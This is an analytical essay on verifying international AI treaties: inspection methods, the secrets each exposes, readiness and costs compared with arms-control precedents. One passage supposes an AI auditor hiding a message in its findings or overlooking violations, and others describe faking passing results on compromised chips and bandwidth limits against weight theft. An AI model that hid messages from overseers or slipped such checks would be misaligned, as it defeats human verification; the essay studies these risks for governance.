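The most detailed plan comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. (Its lead author, Mauricio Baker, is not the Baker who studied the Pershing sites in 1983.) They considered rules for AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, roughly what it takes to train a leading model. Each host would declare what computing equipment it owned and what it had used it for. Inspectors would then have four questions to answer:

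1. Did the host do the declared work, such as training a certain model, in the way it described?
2. Did that work follow the rules? For example, did the model pass a required safety test?
3. Did the host also use its declared data centres for something else?
4. Does the host have data centres that it has not declared?

Each check would also expose collateral information.

| What inspectors check | What else they could learn |
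|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | the host's total computing power, its network design and cooling |
| Size of a training run | how efficiently the host trains, and when its next model is due |
| Code and data used in training | algorithmic secrets and the sources of the data |
| Safety measures and test results | what an unreleased model can do, and how to get around its safeguards |
| Samples of a model's work for users | customers' private data |

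Baker and colleagues consider a list of chips much less sensitive than a record of their use, because the record would include the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets, but they point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. That precedent may reassure hosts less after the bombing of Iran's inspected nuclear sites.

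A model's output can be a state secret too. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the National Security Agency urged "immediate" upgrades to cryptography in December 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that they had found weaknesses in widely used encryption while testing unreleased models. The companies kept the methods to themselves. A foreign inspector who had sampled those models' output that autumn might have learned how to attack other countries' communications.

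### A terabyte and a paragraph

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, the numbers learned in training, and each takes up one byte. The model would take up one terabyte, which fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. A connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second would copy the model's 8 trillion bits in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

A host can prevent this kind of theft with ordinary precautions. It can ban visitors' devices, search people at the door and block the ports on its machines. It can also limit the speed of the line that carries inspection results out of the building. At 1,000 bits a second, copying the same model over that line would take about 250 years.

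An algorithmic secret, an unpublished method for building or training a model, may be much smaller than the model itself. A paragraph of 1,000 characters takes up about 8,000 bits, a billionth of the size of the model, and would pass through the slow line in eight seconds. An inspector who understood the method could also remember it, and hosts could not prevent that by taking away phones and reading notebooks, as the British and Norwegian hosts did.

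If inspectors received only yes-or-no answers, they would need about 8,000 of them to spell out the paragraph, or fewer if they compressed the text. A host could therefore limit the number of questions as well as the speed of the line. Baker and colleagues suggest that the host also check the contents of outgoing data when it knows what the answer should look like.

An inspector's country would still need a factory, skilled workers and years of tests to build a missile its inspector had seen. Stolen model weights are far more useful, since a thief with suitable chips could run the model the same day. Using a stolen training method still requires chips, data and engineers, but a rival important enough to sign an AI treaty would probably have all of these and might lack only the method.

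The closest historical parallel is Dixie Chemical's fear of losing its production methods, but the sums at stake in AI could be much larger. For example, a method that cut the computing needed for a billion-dollar training run by a fifth would save a rival $200 million on every run of that size.

### Counting chips away from the laboratory

The simplest proposal keeps inspectors away from researchers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, describes inspectors who visit data centres, count chips and install cameras to make sure no chips are removed. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start this immediately if they allowed physical access.

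Inspectors would not have to open every server. Suppose a host declares 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers but has secretly removed the chips from 1 per cent of the servers. Inspectors who opened 300 servers at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one empty one, and would see inside fewer than 3 per cent of the host's servers.

Visual inspection protects the most valuable secrets well, because nobody can read a model's weights by looking at a rack of servers. Inspectors could still learn how the host connects and cools its chips, though the host could cover some of the cabling, as missile crews covered warheads. The host would also want to supply the inspectors' tools, since an instrument held close to a working server might pick up its electrical signals.

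Scher and Thiergart also encourage developers to build AI data centres apart from other data centres and from sensitive military sites. General Dynamics benefited from a similar separation between its plants in San Diego. A company that already runs AI training, ordinary business computing and secret government work in one complex would have to move some of it or accept more exposure.

An independent count could be valuable even between allies. At a hearing in December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, on whether he had really "counted every one" of the chips shipped to a firm called Megaspeed, according to Hashim and colleagues. Members of Congress were investigating whether chips had reached China through Megaspeed.

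But counting chips does not show what they are being used for. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that AI research looks harder to detect than the activities covered by past arms treaties. Data centres and chips are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and researchers can test a new idea on relatively few chips. Counting therefore works much better for a treaty that caps computing than for one that bans a line of research.

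### Devices that both sides examine

To learn what the chips are doing without sending people to look, inspectors could rely on equipment. One option uses a security feature called Confidential Computing, which some AI chips already have. It would work much like the information barriers designed for warheads:

1. The host and the inspectors agree on a test program, and both examine its code.
2. The host supplies its model in encrypted form, and the inspectors supply their test questions in the same way.
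3. The chip decrypts both only for the agreed program, and runs it.
4. The chip releases the agreed answer, such as pass or fail, with a digital signature to prove which program produced it.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has piloted the technique with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for use between rivals. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. In 2024 alone, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and its competitor AMD's versions of such features. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw once a chip is made, and replacing four million Nvidia chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

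A host could exploit these weaknesses to fake a passing result, and the inspecting side could exploit them to extract the model. The host has an extra reason to worry if the chips come from the inspecting side's industry, as they would if the United States inspected a Chinese data centre that used American chips.

Separate devices attached to the chips could be simpler and easier to secure. A network tap records a sample of the data that chips exchange, while a power meter records only their electricity use. The tap gives inspectors better evidence but exposes the host more, because the data may include parts of the model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway device that would capture and process a cluster's traffic so that the two sides could check it later using methods they both trust. Inspectors would still need another way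 to find undeclared chips, which the design does not address.

A meter reveals much less, but its readings are imprecise. Suppose 10,000 chips run for 90 days, or 900,000 chip-days, and the host's declarations account for 700,000. Inspectors would ask about the remaining 200,000, which is equivalent to about 2,200 chips running for the whole period. But if the readings could be wrong by 10 per cent, the host could use 1,000 chips for secret work for all 90 days without inspectors noticing.

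Any such device could hide a transmitter, as the UN's camera equipment in Iraq reportedly hid antennas, so a host would want to examine it closely. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, published design. The host would scan the devices, take a random sample apart and physically limit what they could send. The inspectors would seal them and check the seals for tampering. Precise results might require a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions.

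*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies this approach to government projects, including military ones. A device could confirm that a training run had met the agreed requirements without revealing the model's size or exact test scores. The data centre could stay disconnected from the internet, and only a short statement of compliance would leave it. This would suit a host with military secrets, but the statement would cover only data centres with the devices installed.

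### Re-running samples in a shared building

Inspectors who have a host's description of a training run still need to know whether it is true. RAND's Baker and colleagues describe a way to test it on a small, separate group of computers that they call a trusted cluster. A check might go as follows:

1. During training, the host saves copies of the unfinished model at regular intervals, with the code and data it used between them.
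2. The inspectors pick a few intervals at random.
3. The host brings the material for those intervals to the cluster.
4. The cluster repeats the work and compares the result with the host's next saved copy.
5. The inspectors learn only whether the two match closely enough.

The inspecting side would supply and operate the computers so the host could not rig them. The host would control the room around them. It would block wired and radio signals, perhaps with a large metal cage, and would watch the screens and search the operators as they left.

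This method puts the host's most valuable secrets in one place, on a rival's machines. A terabyte of weights should be fairly safe there if the host checks everything that leaves, including the computers themselves. An operator who sees the training code is a greater danger. The host would presumably insist that operators only start and stop the program, which would make it hard for them to find out why a test had failed.

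A cheating host might also fabricate records of a run that never took place, and the researchers' tests for detecting this are unfinished. If inspectors responded by asking to read the code themselves, the host would lose much of the protection that the cluster was supposed to provide.

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a similar combination of simple, single-purpose devices at the host's sites and a data centre that both sides have verified. Even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, they thought states that made a serious effort could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years.

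### Inspectors who forget

Somebody has to decide what to test, and investigators will want to follow up odd results, but each extra result gives them more information to take home. Baker and colleagues therefore compare three kinds of tester. A fixed program reveals the least, but its designers have to foresee every trick. Human auditors can adapt, but they remember what they see. The host could limit how much they see, and volunteers might agree to live in isolation for a time. An AI auditor could adapt as a person does, and the host could wipe its memory afterwards.

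Wiping an AI auditor's memory would directly address the problem of inspectors remembering a paragraph they have read. In 2025 Baker and colleagues thought it unclear when AI systems would be capable and reliable enough for the job. Models have since become much more capable, so trust now looks like the harder problem. The host would fear that an auditor supplied by the inspecting state might hide a message in its findings, and the inspectors would fear that one supplied by the host would overlook violations. An inspecting state that brought its own best model into a rival's building would also put that model's weights within the rival's reach.

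A third party could ease some of these fears. Baker and colleagues expect hosts to trust an outside body's good faith more readily than a rival's, though such a body would take longer to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence services. They also mention a national inspection office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. Given UNSCOM's history, a host would have reason to worry that those interviewers also work for someone else.

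Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but they bring inspectors into direct contact with people who know a developer's secrets. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google named 1,254 for the first Gemini models. Baker and colleagues recommend such programmes because a violation involving that many people would be hard to keep secret. But a foreign intelligence service could use the interview schedule to identify people worth recruiting. Baker and colleagues would restrict the interviews to narrow, agreed questions, much as the INF Treaty limited inspectors by requiring them to put their questions through an escort.

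### What is ready now

The researchers' estimates of readiness differ mainly because they have different methods in mind.

| Method | Main exposure for the host | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, with cameras | site layout and computing power | could start immediately, according to Scher and Thiergart |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | algorithmic secrets | needs little preparation, but effectiveness unclear, according to Baker and colleagues |
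| Power meters | amount and timing of work | technical problems unsolved, according to Baker and colleagues |
| Network taps | traffic, possibly including weights | strongest versions need redesigned hardware, according to Baker and colleagues |
| Security features in chips | little if they work, the whole model if they fail | may require replacing chips, according to Baker and colleagues |
| Trusted clusters | weights, code and data in a guarded room | not yet built; tests for false records unfinished, according to Baker and colleagues |

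The survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites Brundage and colleagues, who rank AI audits by level of assurance and consider the top level not yet feasible. That level includes short-notice visits and taking samples of hardware apart.

Scher and Thiergart argue that giving inspectors more physical access can often make up for missing technology, if governments have the political will. They are probably right that access can give inspectors the confidence they need, but it would also put the host's secrets at risk. Governments could send people to count chips and interview staff now, while the devices that would let inspectors check a model without learning its secrets still need years of work. A treaty signed in a hurry, perhaps after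 an accident, would therefore have to rely on counting chips, which proves little, or on interviews in which staff could reveal much of what the host wants to protect.

Funding for the missing technology was small when Baker and colleagues wrote. They counted $4.1 million in grants for one family of devices in 2024, and funders expected to spend another $2 million to $10 million on a wider group in 2025. The high-end total of $14.1 million is less than the US Energy Department's estimate, in 1990s dollars, for setting up portal monitoring at Pantex and running it for a year.

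*The Closing Window* (2026) is more sceptical that governments would trust the monitoring of working chips. It considers a last resort in which the host turns the chips off and rival inspectors confirm this. That would be one of the safest inspections for the host's secrets, because inspectors can check that a chip is off without learning what it was used for. But the host would lose the use of its data centre, so it would probably agree only in an emergency.

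### Who gets inside AI companies today

AI companies already let some outsiders examine their models. Besides the British pilot with Anthropic, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) agreed in December 2026 to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The deadline is part of a nonbinding accord with the White House (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups had complained to Senate leaders that voluntary openness goes only as far as the companies allow, and had called for mandatory, independent audits.

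Members of Congress have proposed much deeper access. A draft of the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them, according to Hashim and colleagues. Two competing bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would leave the testing to independent organisations. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, the sponsors promise civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models.

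An evaluator who works inside a company every day would see far more than a visiting inspector. The arrangement would resemble the one at Magna, except that the resident inspectors there worked outside the plant. A company might still prefer an evaluator from its own government to a short visit from a rival. The government can check its employees' backgrounds and prosecute those who leak, whereas arms inspectors usually have immunity. Any secrets that reached the government would also stay in the company's own country.

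Even so, the company has to consider who else might receive its information. In November 2026, staff at the Commerce Department's AI evaluation centre were reporting informally to a White House office, an arrangement that raised concerns about the centre's independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A private auditor who works for several developers could unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

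A dispute at OpenAI suggests how hard it can be to agree on what outsiders may be told. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, saying they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers denied this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out.

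The public record does not show who was right, but the disagreement arose over an American evaluator that the company had reason to talk to. If the company hosted Chinese inspectors, or a Chinese laboratory hosted American ones, employees would need to know exactly what they could say and to whom. A treaty that relied on whistleblowers would also have to stop a host from punishing them under its confidentiality rules.

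None of these outsiders works for a rival state, but their access shows that a company can let someone test a model without handing over its weights. It also gives companies practice in preparing for visitors. It is much weaker evidence about hostile inspectors, because friendly evaluators do not usually try to steal anything.

### Utah and Pantex beside a data centre

American consumer prices are roughly two and a half times their 1990 level and have about doubled since the Pantex study of the late 1990s. The table adjusts some of the earlier costs for this inflation and compares them with a data centre of 100,000 chips. The chips alone would cost $3 billion at the price Baker and colleagues use.

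| Cost | At the time | Today, roughly | Share of $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications security around Magna | $100 million | $250 million | 8% |
| Hosting at Magna, each year (CBO's highest forecast) | $30 million | $75 million | 2.5% |
| Portal monitoring at Pantex, first visit (planned) | $12 million | $25 million | 0.8% |
| Portal monitoring at Pantex, each year (planned) | $7 million | $14 million | 0.5% |

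The real shares would be smaller, because the table leaves out the building, power supply and network. The largest developers also use more chips. For a million chips at the same price, the communications work around Magna would add less than 1 per cent.

These comparisons show only that a data centre's owner could afford protection on the scale of Utah or Pantex. A modern laboratory might need more, for example if its researchers work in several cities and share files all day. The $120 billion that Baker and colleagues give for replacing insecure chips is 480 times the Magna bill in today's money, but it would pay for millions of chips across the whole industry.

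Lost time could also cost more than guards and walls. If $3 billion of chips last four years, each day of use costs about $2 million. Planners at Pantex feared that inspectors might stop production for up to 60 working days a year. A data centre that stood idle that long would waste about $120 million a year, more than eight times the yearly cost of portal monitoring at Pantex in today's dollars. Counting chips should not require a stoppage anywhere near that long, because inspectors could open servers already switched off for repair, but repeated visits to a laboratory during a large training run might cause one.

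### Is the obstacle money or lost secrets?

Money and delay arguably matter most. Developers already have to protect their weights against hackers and foreign intelligence services, so much of what they spent to prepare for inspectors would be useful anyway, as better telephone security was in Utah. Algorithmic secrets also lose value quickly, because researchers change employers and competitors find the same methods independently. An inspector may therefore only bring forward a loss that would have happened within a year or two, whereas the cost of new chips or a month's delay is certain. Cost helped shrink START's inspections, and AI companies could press their governments for similar cuts.

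The opposing argument starts from the fact that nobody can take back a copied model. A thief can make more copies, and the owner may never find out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weights of a leading model are worth $50 billion to its owner and an inspection adds a 1 per cent chance of losing them. The expected loss is $500 million, twice the Magna bill in today's dollars. Nobody has published a good estimate of either number, but the expected loss would exceed the price of guards and walls unless the added chance were very small.

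A leak could also defeat the purpose of the treaty. If states restrict a model because it could help people make weapons, an inspector who steals the weights gives another government that ability, whereas an inspector who photographs a banned missile does not create another one. Even a stolen training method could help a rival build a restricted model sooner and with fewer chips, which would make the violation harder to detect.

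For weights, the second argument is strong in theory, but a host can greatly reduce the risk. A terabyte of data can leave only by wire, radio signal or physical object, and the host can control all three for far less than the price of the chips. A host that keeps inspectors in the server halls and lets only short answers out probably faces less danger from them than from its own staff or from hackers.

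Spending on security does much less to protect a method that an inspector can remember. The host can keep inspectors away from code and researchers, but then they cannot check whether developers follow rules about how models are trained. Losing secrets is therefore the more serious obstacle to a treaty that regulates research or training methods. For a treaty that only limits the number of chips, cost and disruption are more likely to be the main difficulty.

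A treaty could reduce the first problem by delaying the inspection. The host would store sealed records of its training runs, and inspectors would examine them a year or two later, when rivals would probably have caught up with the methods. The records would then be less useful to rivals, but inspectors might discover a violation only after the forbidden model had been in use for a year.
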